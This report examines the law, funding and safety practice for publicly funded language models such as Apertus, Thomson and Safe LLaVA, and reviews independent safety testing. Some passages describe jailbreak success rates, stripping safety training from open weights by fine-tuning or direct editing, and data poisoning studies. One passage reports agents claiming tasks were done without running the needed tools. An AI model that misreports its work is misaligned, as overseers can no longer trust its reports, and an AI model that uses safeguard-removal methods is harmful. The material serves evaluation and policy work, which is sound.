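Under British equality law, companies must not discriminate unlawfully, and public authorities must also actively consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The ruling gives public bodies a legal reason to prefer models whose developers publish their data, which is one of the better practical arguments for a model like Apertus or GPT-NL. The duty falls mainly on the public body that uses the model, whether the model came from a university or from OpenAI.

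Procurement law can make a safety requirement public and measurable. Under the Procurement Act 2023, British authorities must normally set at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million, and must regularly publish assessments of the supplier's performance against them. A ministry buying a benefits chatbot could make the rate of harmful errors one of these indicators. But the law lets the ministry choose the indicators, and it could choose only measures of speed and cost.

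Subsidy rules focus on competition. A British ministry that subsidises a company must show that the money addresses a market failure or an inequity, is proportionate, and pays for something the company would not otherwise do. If the ministry justifies a grant by arguing that markets provide too little safety, it should be able to name the additional safety work the grant will fund. An investment on ordinary commercial terms does not count as a subsidy, so a state fund that buys shares often does not have to show any of this. Under EU state aid rules, a company must usually pay part of the cost of a research project, while a university's independent, non-commercial research can receive full funding.

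Public funding is also subject to audit. Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether a department spent its money well, and Taiwan's Control Yuan investigated TAIDE's staffing and data. The EU's standard grant agreement lets the Commission audit a project, normally for up to two years after the final payment, and reduce the grant if the recipient broke its terms. An auditor checks what a developer did against what it promised. If the agreement requires a model with 70 billion parameters but doesn't mention safety tests, a project can pass the audit without running any.

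The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives research organisations a legal advantage. They may copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Everyone else must respect an opt-out, such as one on a newspaper's website. A non-profit university qualifies as a research organisation, but a partnership may not if a company controls it and gets preferential access to the results. In 2024 a court in Hamburg accepted that a non-profit group was doing scientific research when it built a free dataset of images and captions.

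This advantage may end when a model is released. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider's copyright policy to identify and respect opt-outs, with no exception for universities. How the two laws fit together is debatable, but the cautious course is to honour the opt-outs, as Apertus's developers did.

European data protection law gives public and private developers different grounds for training on personal data. Private developers usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR does not let public authorities use that ground for their official tasks, so they generally need a task that the law has given them. Special provisions for scientific research make it easier to reuse data, but they depend on the purpose of the work and are open to private companies too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which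 amended the AI Act, now lets more developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, which are the same for public and private developers.

### One model, three developers

Suppose three developers each train the same 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and release it in the EU under a permissive open licence. The first is a consortium of public universities with a grant and time on a public supercomputer. The second is a company that receives a subsidy for the project. The third is a private laboratory that uses only its investors' money.

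| | University consortium | Subsidised company | Private laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties | Copyright policy and data summary | The same | The same |
| Copying text for research | Owners cannot opt out | Owners can opt out | Owners can opt out |
| Usual ground for using personal data | Public task | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| Freedom of information requests | Usually covered | Only for what the funder holds | Not covered |
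| Public audit of the project | Yes | Yes | No |
| No-fault liability for the free release | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Compulsory safety tests | Only if the grant requires them | Only if the subsidy requires them | None |

The liability row reflects a new EU directive that covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers of defective software pay for injuries and damaged property even if they were not careless. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect the universities but probably not a company that gives away a model to attract customers. The universities may therefore be harder to sue than private developers, even though they are more open to freedom of information requests. A business that builds the universities' model into a product it sells is liable for defects in that product.

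Changing the model or how it is released would affect the developers' legal duties more than changing the funder. If the company began charging for commercial licences, it would have to give regulators and customers full technical documentation. If any of the three trained the model on 25 trillion tokens, the model would pass the EU threshold, and its developer would have to evaluate it and report serious incidents. If the consortium launched its own public chatbot, it would also have to mark the chatbot's output as artificial in a machine-readable form.

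Public money could make the biggest difference in the last row of the table. A contract can impose a safety test on the private laboratory only if the laboratory wants something in return, whereas the universities and the subsidised company need their funder's agreement before they start. The funder could require an independent red-team test before the weights are released, hold back the final payment until the developer has fixed the worst failures, and require the developer to publish the results. These terms would go well beyond what the AI Act requires for a model of this size.

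### Which state-backed developers have made safety promises

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to define in its framework what level of severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

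The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and helps a provider show that it complies with the AI Act, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance by other means.

The table covers six developers with government backing. Its last column is based on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 companies had published safety frameworks.

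| Developer | Link to a government | Seoul commitments | EU code, August 2025 list | Framework on METR's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, maker of Falcon | Abu Dhabi government institute | Signed | No | No |
| G42 | Investment from an Abu Dhabi state fund | Signed | No | Yes |
| Naver | Entered South Korea's national contest | Signed | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Canadian public funding | Signed | Signed | Yes |
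| Mistral | French public investment | Signed | Signed | No |
| Aleph Alpha | German public support | No | Signed | No |

Three of the five Seoul signatories in the table had therefore kept the promise to publish. The Technology Innovation Institute, the closest of the six developers to a government laboratory, was one of the two that had not. Government ownership evidently did not make a developer more likely to keep its promise, though five cases are too few to show a pattern. The frameworks also differ in substance. G42 set thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, while Naver planned to evaluate its most capable models every three months, and sooner if their abilities grew sixfold.

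Signing the EU code may commit a developer to less than it appears to. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a signatory with no such models has in practice promised only transparency and respect for copyright. A signatory that does have them must give the Commission a safety framework, but does not always have to publish all of it.

The consortia behind Apertus, GPT-NL and OpenEuroLLM are on neither list. This is understandable, because the Seoul commitments were meant for companies at the frontier. The commitments would matter much more if Europe or South Korea carried out its plans to build a public model near the frontier.

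South Korea has already passed up one chance to reward such promises. Naver was the only one of the five original contestants that had signed the Seoul commitments, and it had published its framework before the contest began. The ministry still removed Naver's cloud subsidiary from the contest for failing the independence test. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, which are still competing, have not signed. The ministry could write the Seoul commitments into the agreements under which it supplies chips for the third round, so that a team that broke them would risk losing its computing power.

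## The safety measures in publicly funded models

The law requires very little safety work on models the size of most publicly funded ones, so developers decide how much to do. The Swiss team behind Apertus has documented its choices in unusual detail. It put much of its effort into the training data, because anyone who downloads an open model can undo what its developers teach it after the initial training. Developers in Singapore, Japan and South Korea have worked more on harms specific to their own languages and societies.

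### Consent and personal data in Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners objected to AI crawlers. Owners object through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may copy. Developers who respect the file usually apply the version that was in place when the crawler visited, so they keep pages copied before the owner objected. The oldest of these crawls date from 2013, when few owners were thinking about AI training.

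The Swiss team applied site owners' objections to AI crawling retroactively. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to two large public collections and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then fetched each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the data in other languages.

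If the team could not find a robots.txt file for a site, it took this as consent and kept the site's text. An author's objection also does not remove copies of an article on other websites, and no crawler rule can fix this.

To protect personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. Software can recognise all three by their format. It cannot find a name next to a medical diagnosis this way, although that could hurt someone much more if the model repeated it. The team did not run this filter on code and mathematics because it raised too many false alarms there.

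A third filter removed toxic text. The team trained classifiers in nine languages on examples of violence, abuse and bias based on race, gender, religion or disability, then deleted the 5 percent of documents in each language that scored as most toxic. Because the classifiers were trained to detect these kinds of content, they would probably have missed a calmly written guide to growing a dangerous virus.

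### How the Goldfish loss limits memorisation

A model that sees the same passage many times may learn to recite it, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. The Swiss team reduced this risk by changing the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. It used a version called the Goldfish loss:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

P is the probability the model gives to the real next token, xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts towards the loss and 0 if the software skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Ordinary training counts every token, but Apertus's developers skipped about 1 in 50, roughly 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.

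The software has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, because otherwise the repeated copies would eventually reveal them all. It therefore uses a fixed rule to convert the previous 50 tokens into a number, a process called hashing. That number determines whether the software skips the next token, so identical passages have identical gaps.

To reproduce the passage, the finished model has to guess at each gap. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model had an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) of guessing each one correctly, it would get all ten right about 11 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

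The developers tested the method by planting passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some of them 128 times. They gave the model the start of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. Their main score was the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, as a share of the original. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.188 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.178 on passages that were not planted. Its longest unbroken match averaged six or seven tokens on planted passages and five on unseen ones.

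These scores could have been low only because the model tended to repeat itself when it always chose the most likely token, so the developers reran the test with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The text became almost as varied as the original books, but the scores stayed just as low.

Despite the method, the model largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages. All 22 came from widely copied works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Websites may break the lines of the same text differently, which changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the copies together show the model the whole text. The method therefore protects an article well if it appears on only one newspaper's website, but not a news agency report that hundreds of sites reprint with small changes. A developer who makes publishers a promise like the one GPT-NL's developers made would also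 need to remove near-duplicates.

The Goldfish loss also protects only the wording. The model can still learn the facts in a passage, including dangerous ones.

### Training on a charter

The Swiss team wrote a charter of 11 articles to guide the model on moral, political and cultural questions. The articles include preventing harm, keeping humans in control and leaving licensed professional advice to professionals. The team drew on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality and consensus-building, and then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those who gave a non-neutral answer, an average of 97.3 percent agreed. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article on professional advice.

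The survey shows that the charter is uncontroversial among a small sample, some of whom came from an online panel. Most of the charter's articles are hard to object to in the abstract, and respondents did not rate any of the model's answers. Ratings of the answers by people with different political views would be much better evidence that Apertus reflects Swiss values.

To train Apertus on the charter, the team sorted its prompts into about 381,000 ordinary ones and 73,000 controversial ones. For the controversial prompts, it gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it score candidate answers from 1 to 9. The training software compared each score with those of ten answers from Apertus. An answer that scored at least as high as seven of the ten received a reward of 0.7. Training then made highly rewarded answers more likely while keeping Apertus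 close to its starting point.

The model therefore learned Swiss values as Qwen interpreted them, and any political bias in Qwen could have affected the scores.

### What Apertus scored on safety tests

The developers compared Apertus with other open models on several safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, both direct ones and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. BBQ tests for social bias, and ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise implied toxicity.

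| Model | Direct harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Fulfilled with human-written jailbreaks (%) | BBQ (%, higher is better) | ToxiGen (%, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 10.3 | 36.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 16.2 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 5.3 | 8.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 9.7 | 25.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.7 | 41.6 | 72.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.1 | 10.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 |

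The larger Apertus model handled direct requests better than the Llama and Qwen models of similar size, but it fulfilled more than a third of the requests that came with jailbreaks. This was partly because Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to pursue jailbreak resistance, since people can retrain an open model to remove it. They left protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model, who can add filters.

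Their reasoning applies to attackers who download the weights. It applies less well to a chatbot on a website, where users can type a jailbreak but cannot retrain the model. EuroLLM, which the European Union helped fund, shows that a public open model can resist jailbreaks much better. However, a model can also score well on HarmBench by refusing too many requests or by being too weak to give a useful harmful answer.

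Apertus's scores on another benchmark, LinguaSafe, hardly varied across 12 languages. This is a strength because people can often get around a model's refusals by translating a request into a less common language. In the crime category, where lower scores are better, the larger model scored 39.1 in English, 38.1 in Vietnamese and 44.0 in Korean. The developers acknowledge that 12 languages are far fewer than the 1,811 in the training data.

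### The successor, Apertus 1.5

The same institutions have since extended both models to understand images and audio. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the original models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. They kept the Goldfish loss and also applied it to image and audio tokens.

Respecting opt-outs was harder with images. From one large collection of illustrated web pages, the team removed only pages from sites known to object, about 2 percent of the collection. Keeping only pages from sites whose robots.txt files it had on record would have discarded about 96 percent. The team therefore trained on many images from sites whose wishes it did not know. Some other datasets do not record which page an image came from, so the team could not check those. It also relied largely on the datasets' publishers to filter out sexual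 and violent images.

The Apertus team promises to also exclude earlier copies of a page if its owner opts out this year. That keeps the page out of new training, but Apertus 1.5 starts from the original model's weights. If the owner opted out after January 2025, the original model may already have learned from the page, and nobody can simply delete that from the weights.

The developers also added a new charter stage at the end of post-training. The model answers a question, and a judge model reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The software calculates how likely the model would be to produce each token of its answer if it had seen the advice, then trains the model towards those probabilities without showing it the advice. Only the smaller model's training includes this stage. The larger model got worse at mathematics when the team tried the stage, so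 they left it out. After the release, they discovered that inconsistent software settings had caused the problem.

The smaller model's charter score had already risen by 22.5 points in the previous stage, in which the judge rated answers only for helpfulness. Much of the charter score may therefore reflect general helpfulness. The same stage also raised the average safety score by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger.

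Xu and colleagues also tried letting the model criticise its own answers. This version followed the charter better, winning 73.2 percent of comparisons where the version with the outside judge won 67.4 percent, but its mathematics performance fell by about 3 percent. They chose the outside judge, which may be right for most users, but a government that paid specifically for national values might have chosen differently.

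### Local harms in Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea

AI Singapore has warned in the documentation of its SEA-LION models that it has not aligned them for safety, and that developers should do their own safety training. Much of its regional safety work has gone into separate tools. Its SEA-HELM test suite checks whether models can detect toxic text in languages including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It has also built SEA-Guard, a family of classifiers trained on examples specific to Southeast Asian cultures to screen prompts and answers for harm. A government can put such a classifier in front of any model, including a foreign one, and update it without retraining the model, but the classifier protects people only if whoever runs the service installs it.

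In Japan, the research group LLM-jp, organised by the National Institute of Informatics, made AnswerCarefully, a dataset of 1,800 questions that need careful handling, each with a reference answer. People wrote the questions in Japanese to reflect life in Japan, instead of translating an English set. The reference answers are the most useful part because they let developers teach a model how to respond to a person in difficulty, whom a bare refusal might leave worse off. LLM-jp found that training a Japanese model on the dataset made it safer without making its ordinary answers less useful.

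LG AI Research, one of the three teams left in the Korean contest, based the safety work for its K-EXAONE model on a list of more than 200 risk categories in four groups: universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivities and future risks from AI. LG wrote test questions for the categories. The questions cover local disputes that an English benchmark would miss, and those on future risks raise dangers that most national programmes ignore. But a written question can only test how a model talks about such a danger. To find out whether an agent would evade its operators' control, testers have to give it tools and watch what it does.

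South Korea's science ministry also funded Safe LLaVA, a model from the state institute ETRI that answers questions about images. Its distinctive feature is a built-in guard module that sorts harmful content into about 20 categories, from violence to medical and legal advice. The model then declines to answer and explains why. ETRI applied the same design to versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, making six models in all.

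ETRI's benchmark for these models has about 1,700 images and more than 4,000 questions and answers. It covers every combination of safe and unsafe images and text, including cases where the image and text are harmless separately but unsafe together. Safe LLaVA gave safe responses 93 percent of the time and Safe Qwen 97 percent. In one example, the model refused to explain pickpocketing to a user who supplied a photo of someone doing it.

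ETRI built both the models and the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. ETRI also did not report in its announcement how often the guard refuses harmless requests, which matters because the guard covers medical and legal advice. The guard has an advantage over SEA-Guard in that users get it automatically with the weights, though a dishonest user can bypass it.

### Thomson and a publicly written constitution

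The Swiss researchers wrote their own charter but plan to open it to wider participation. Thomson, a model from August 2026, uses the Public AI Constitution, which an open project develops through public contributions and debate. The information company Thomson Reuters built the model with Imperial College London and two American companies, DatologyAI and Lambda (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). No government body appears among these partners, so Thomson is best treated as a company's model built with help from a public university. Its developers call it "SovereignAI", but they mean an organisation's independence, which need not involve a state.

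The team started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. It compared the model's internal activity on politically sensitive and neutral prompts, found the pattern that distinguished the two, and edited the weights to suppress that pattern. This step needed no training. The team then trained the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one followed the constitution. Experts wrote or corrected some of these answers, and other AI models rewrote the rest.

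The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 for the original Qwen3.5 model to 97.3 for the finished Thomson. Two other Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 33.5 and 31.3 on the same test. These results suggest that political bias is a serious but fixable problem, which is useful for a government that keeps Chinese weights as a fallback. The final training run cost less than $450,000, though the developers put the cost of the whole project at about $40 million. Qwen3.5's low score is also a reason to check the judgments of the older Qwen model that scored Apertus's answers on controversial questions.

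Changing the model's values temporarily damaged its defences. In adversarial tests, the original Qwen model scored 95.9, the version with only its values changed scored 78.8, and the finished Thomson scored 93.4. The developers had found a drop of only 0.8 points on a separate benchmark of unsafe requests, but they ran it with the model's reasoning mode switched off, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a team that relied on that benchmark alone would have missed most of the damage. Chen and colleagues do not claim that Thomson always follows the constitution.

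### Why safeguards in open weights can be removed

Thomson's developers changed another company's model to make it more even-handed, and other people can use similar methods to make a model more dangerous. During pretraining, a model learns some things that could help an attacker. Post-training mostly teaches it when to withhold that knowledge, which stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can stop the model from refusing by training it a little further or editing it directly.

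Removing a model's safety training takes far less work than building the model. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by screening the data customers uploaded, but the developer of an open model can't screen what others use to fine-tune their own copies.

Safeguards applied to the training data last longer than those added later because the model never learns the dangerous material, so an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than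 safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their ability in other subjects. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

The Swiss team makes a sound case for working on the training data, but its filters targeted personal identifiers, toxic language and content from websites whose owners objected, not knowledge of weapons. Apertus therefore has lasting protection for copyright and some protection for privacy, but its protection against deliberate misuse depends mainly on post-training that people can remove.

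A weapons filter would not have addressed every risk either. It works best on specialised knowledge that few honest users need, but hacking builds on ordinary programming, which developers want a model to learn.

### Which measure serves which promise

Programme documents use "safe", "reliable" and "trustworthy" in at least seven senses. The table matches each sense with a measure from these models and a metric that would show whether the measure worked.

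| What the government means | Measure that serves it | Metric that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful data | Apertus's retroactive opt-outs and Goldfish loss | Share of training pages whose owners had objected; share of test passages the model can recite |
| Harmless answers | AnswerCarefully; Safe LLaVA's guard module | Harmful requests fulfilled and harmless requests refused, reported together |
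| Factual accuracy | Preference training for truthfulness | Rate of harmful errors on the tasks the public will use it for |
| National values or neutrality | The Swiss charter; the Public AI Constitution | Blind ratings of answers by citizens with different politics |
| Cybersecurity | Testing for hidden instructions in text and images | Share of planted instructions that the whole system obeys |
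| No catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Filtering dangerous knowledge from the data; dangerous-capability evaluations | How much the model helps an attacker compared with existing tools, with its refusals removed |
| Continued access | Open weights and a documented training method | Time needed to restore a service on computers the country controls |

A model can do well in one row and poorly in another. For example, Apertus rarely reproduces its training data verbatim, but before post-training, the larger model of the new generation scored only 50.8 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 52.5 percent for the original.

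Official descriptions can blur these differences. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the Apertus project, first advertised its respect for opt-outs, removal of personal data and prevention of memorisation under the heading "Compliant at Scale". Its current website lists the same measures as "Responsible at Scale". "Compliant" was more precise, because a reader could check it against a law.

### What a frontier laboratory adds

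Four months before the first Apertus release, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, describing the model's tests and risks. The biggest difference from Apertus is in dangerous-capability evaluations. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested the model before release. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, so it added classifiers to block dangerous requests and tightened security against theft of the weights.

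The five benchmarks in the first Apertus report measure refusals, toxicity and bias. The Swiss team also manually tested some high-risk uses. For Apertus 1.5, it manually evaluated the model on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cybersecurity, information operations and child sexual abuse.

Manual tests can show whether a model will answer a dangerous question. Measuring how much the answer would help requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, as in Anthropic's trial. Before testing a model with open weights, testers should remove its refusals, because a determined attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released its open model gpt-oss. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. A publicly funded developer could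 run a smaller version of this test.

Tampering with training data is a concern even for a model that anyone may download, though theft of the weights is not. Apertus's developers put a small amount of artificial "poisoned" data into the original model's training to study how attackers might corrupt a model. They published that data, so other researchers can examine its effects.

Monitoring after release is the hardest measure to copy when users run the model themselves. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy to download Apertus 1.5, and the team can then send them updates but cannot see how they use the model. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers will also receive feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton. This feedback is voluntary and meant to improve the model, so people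 who misuse Apertus, for example to write fraud emails, are unlikely to provide it.

Neither arrangement counts as incident reporting, in which the people who run a model must tell its developers about serious harm within a fixed time. A funder could require its developers to run a reporting channel and publish what they learn, and could require every public body that uses the model to report through that channel. This would cost little and would work without control of the weights.

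### Whether weaker models need frontier safeguards

Publicly funded developers can reasonably reply that their models are too weak to need such extensive safety measures. Before post-training, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 43.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. An open Qwen model with fewer than half as many parameters (27 billion) scored 78.0 percent. An attacker who wanted help with a weapon would download Qwen. Spending millions on trials of Apertus would therefore protect almost nobody, and the team could use the money to make the model's answers more accurate.

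The reply is convincing for most catastrophic risks, but it does not cover everyday harm. A weak model is more likely than a strong one to give someone the wrong dose of a medicine. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, even though weaknesses on key tasks limited its competitiveness. A model downloaded that often needs good tests for ordinary errors, whether or not it poses a catastrophic risk.

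A model can also be weak overall but strong in one area. Apertus translates between German and Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Meta's much more widely used Llama 3.3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that models like theirs could give propagandists a new ability to work in small languages. Apertus may be close to the frontier for that misuse, and English test scores would not reveal it.

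Weak models can also become strong. The larger Apertus model's score on a standard programming test rose from 55.9 to 84.6 percent between versions. Thomson's developers brought an open model close to the best commercial ones with at most 368 chips, fewer than half as many as South Korea planned to give each team in its contest. A government that adapts a strong base model could have a near-frontier model within months. The model that the Korean project is building to find software flaws is intended to have a dangerous capability.

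A funder can decide how much safety work each new version of a model needs by comparing it with the best open model already available. The comparison should cover dangerous tasks, in the languages the new model handles best. If the new model gives an attacker no more help than the open one, ordinary safeguards are enough. Otherwise, the developer should finish the more expensive tests before publishing the weights.

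## What independent tests and public-service trials have found

Most published safety scores for publicly funded models come from the models' own developers. Independent testers usually choose the most capable models, which private companies build. A few have tested publicly funded models, and trials in public services show how often an official chatbot gives wrong answers.

### South Korea's safety institute

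South Korea opened the Korea AI Safety Institute in November 2024. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists the dangers the institute is meant to study, including models that could deceive people, copy themselves without permission, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Jeong's *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) describes a visit to the institute, which also tests how well models can hack and how agents behave when they act on their own.

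In December 2025 the science ministry published South Korea's first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kanana Essence 1.5 from the internet company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several safety benchmarks. Both rivals were about a year and a half old by then, so the comparison was not demanding. Kakao is also outside the national model contest, so the result can't be applied to the models the ministry was paying for.

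The institute has tested many more models than it has reported on. In May 2026 it listed 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated over 16 months. ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026) notes that the list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests, but no scores. People in the industry suspected the institute did not want to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the contest, trailed the global leaders.

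It would be awkward for the institute to report such a gap, because it belongs to ETRI, the state research body that built Safe LLaVA, and ETRI answers to the ministry that runs the contest. In June the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible of future evaluations unless the company concerned refuses, an exception that could hide the worst results.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* found that the institute had never tested a model before release, and that South Korea had no legal channel for doing so. Testing after release can still help warn users, and a company can repair a model that it hosts. But if the developer has published the weights, the test comes too late to stop people from downloading a dangerous version.

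### Secret questions in Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute has concentrated on helping companies test their own AI systems. Its guide sets out ten things to check, from harmful output and privacy to whether a system can handle garbled input. The institute asked companies, including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft, to try its free testing software. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026) records a complaint that nobody had defined what result was good enough. Staff therefore could not be sure that a system was ready to use.

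A newer Japanese project, JAI-Trust, is building safety and security benchmarks with questions that developers cannot see in advance. AISI Japan's *JAI-Trust* (2026) describes a planned method in which software on the developer's computer requests a question from a central server, gives it to the model and sends back the answer. The server marks the answers but reveals only the overall result, and it mixes in dummy questions so the developer cannot tell which ones count.

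This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. In May 2026 the project had only a prototype, and its members were still debating which concern mattered more. In a trial that month, they used questions from the AnswerCarefully dataset to test OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had also connected a small model from LLM-jp, which made the dataset, while writing the software, but left it out of the trial.

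The project may hide models' names when it compares scores, because its members worry about helping or harming a company's sales. A ministry could not use anonymous scores to choose a model or check what its grant paid for.

### Joint tests across languages and borders

Many governments fund a model to get one that works well in their own language, so they need to know whether its safeguards work in that language too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports a Singapore-led test of this by the international network of AI safety institutes. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts to cover ten languages, including Korean, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

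The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. AI judges and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. If the prompts were spread evenly over the ten languages and five types of harm, each combination had about 120. When a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of 120 prompts, chance alone can move that figure by about five percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages may not reflect real differences in safety.

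South Korea and Singapore later tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks. According to ZDNet Korea, some agents did their tasks well but still handled private information unsafely, and others reported a task as finished without running the necessary tools. The Korean institute published detailed results and recommendations for the first time, although it replaced the models' names with letters.

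### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some frontier models before their release. Money Today describes one test in which a new OpenAI model attempted a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. But the test shows that the model can complete the attack, which matters most when an ability is dangerous.

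In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before launch. In August 2026 the White House discussed a plan for companies to give government testers up to 30 days with the most powerful closed models. The plan might leave out open-weight models, which would be strange because nobody can withdraw published weights. If other governments copied this exception, most publicly funded models would be exempt.

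CAISI can test open models after release without the developer's permission. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad and so had an interest in this result, but other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the test. Publicly funded developers who adapt Chinese models should repeat it on their own versions, which may inherit the weakness.

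### Which testers have examined publicly funded models

| Tester | Models tested | Publicly funded models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Korea AI Safety Institute | 42 Korean and foreign models | It helped test the national contest's entries in the first round |
| Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center | 163 language models | TAIDE took part in the pilot |
| Artificial Analysis | Models from around the world | All four entries in the second Korean round |
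| International network, language test | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Mistral has received French public investment |
| Japan's JAI-Trust, May 2026 | gpt-4o-mini and a small Qwen | None |
| CAISI, 2025 report | DeepSeek and American models | None |

South Korea and Taiwan have gone furthest, because their governments funded models and set up testing at about the same time. But the Korean ministry combined the institute's safety results with results on other subjects in the contest's national benchmark, and Taiwan's centre concentrates on language, accuracy and national values. The Korean ministry also commissioned the Artificial Analysis scores, according to Seo, but these mainly measure capability.

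Institutes with limited staff rightly test the most dangerous models first, so the public has almost no independent evidence about whether models such as Apertus or GPT-NL are safe.

### What private laboratories let assessors see

Some private laboratories now let outsiders examine much more than a finished model. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR had access similar to employees'. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

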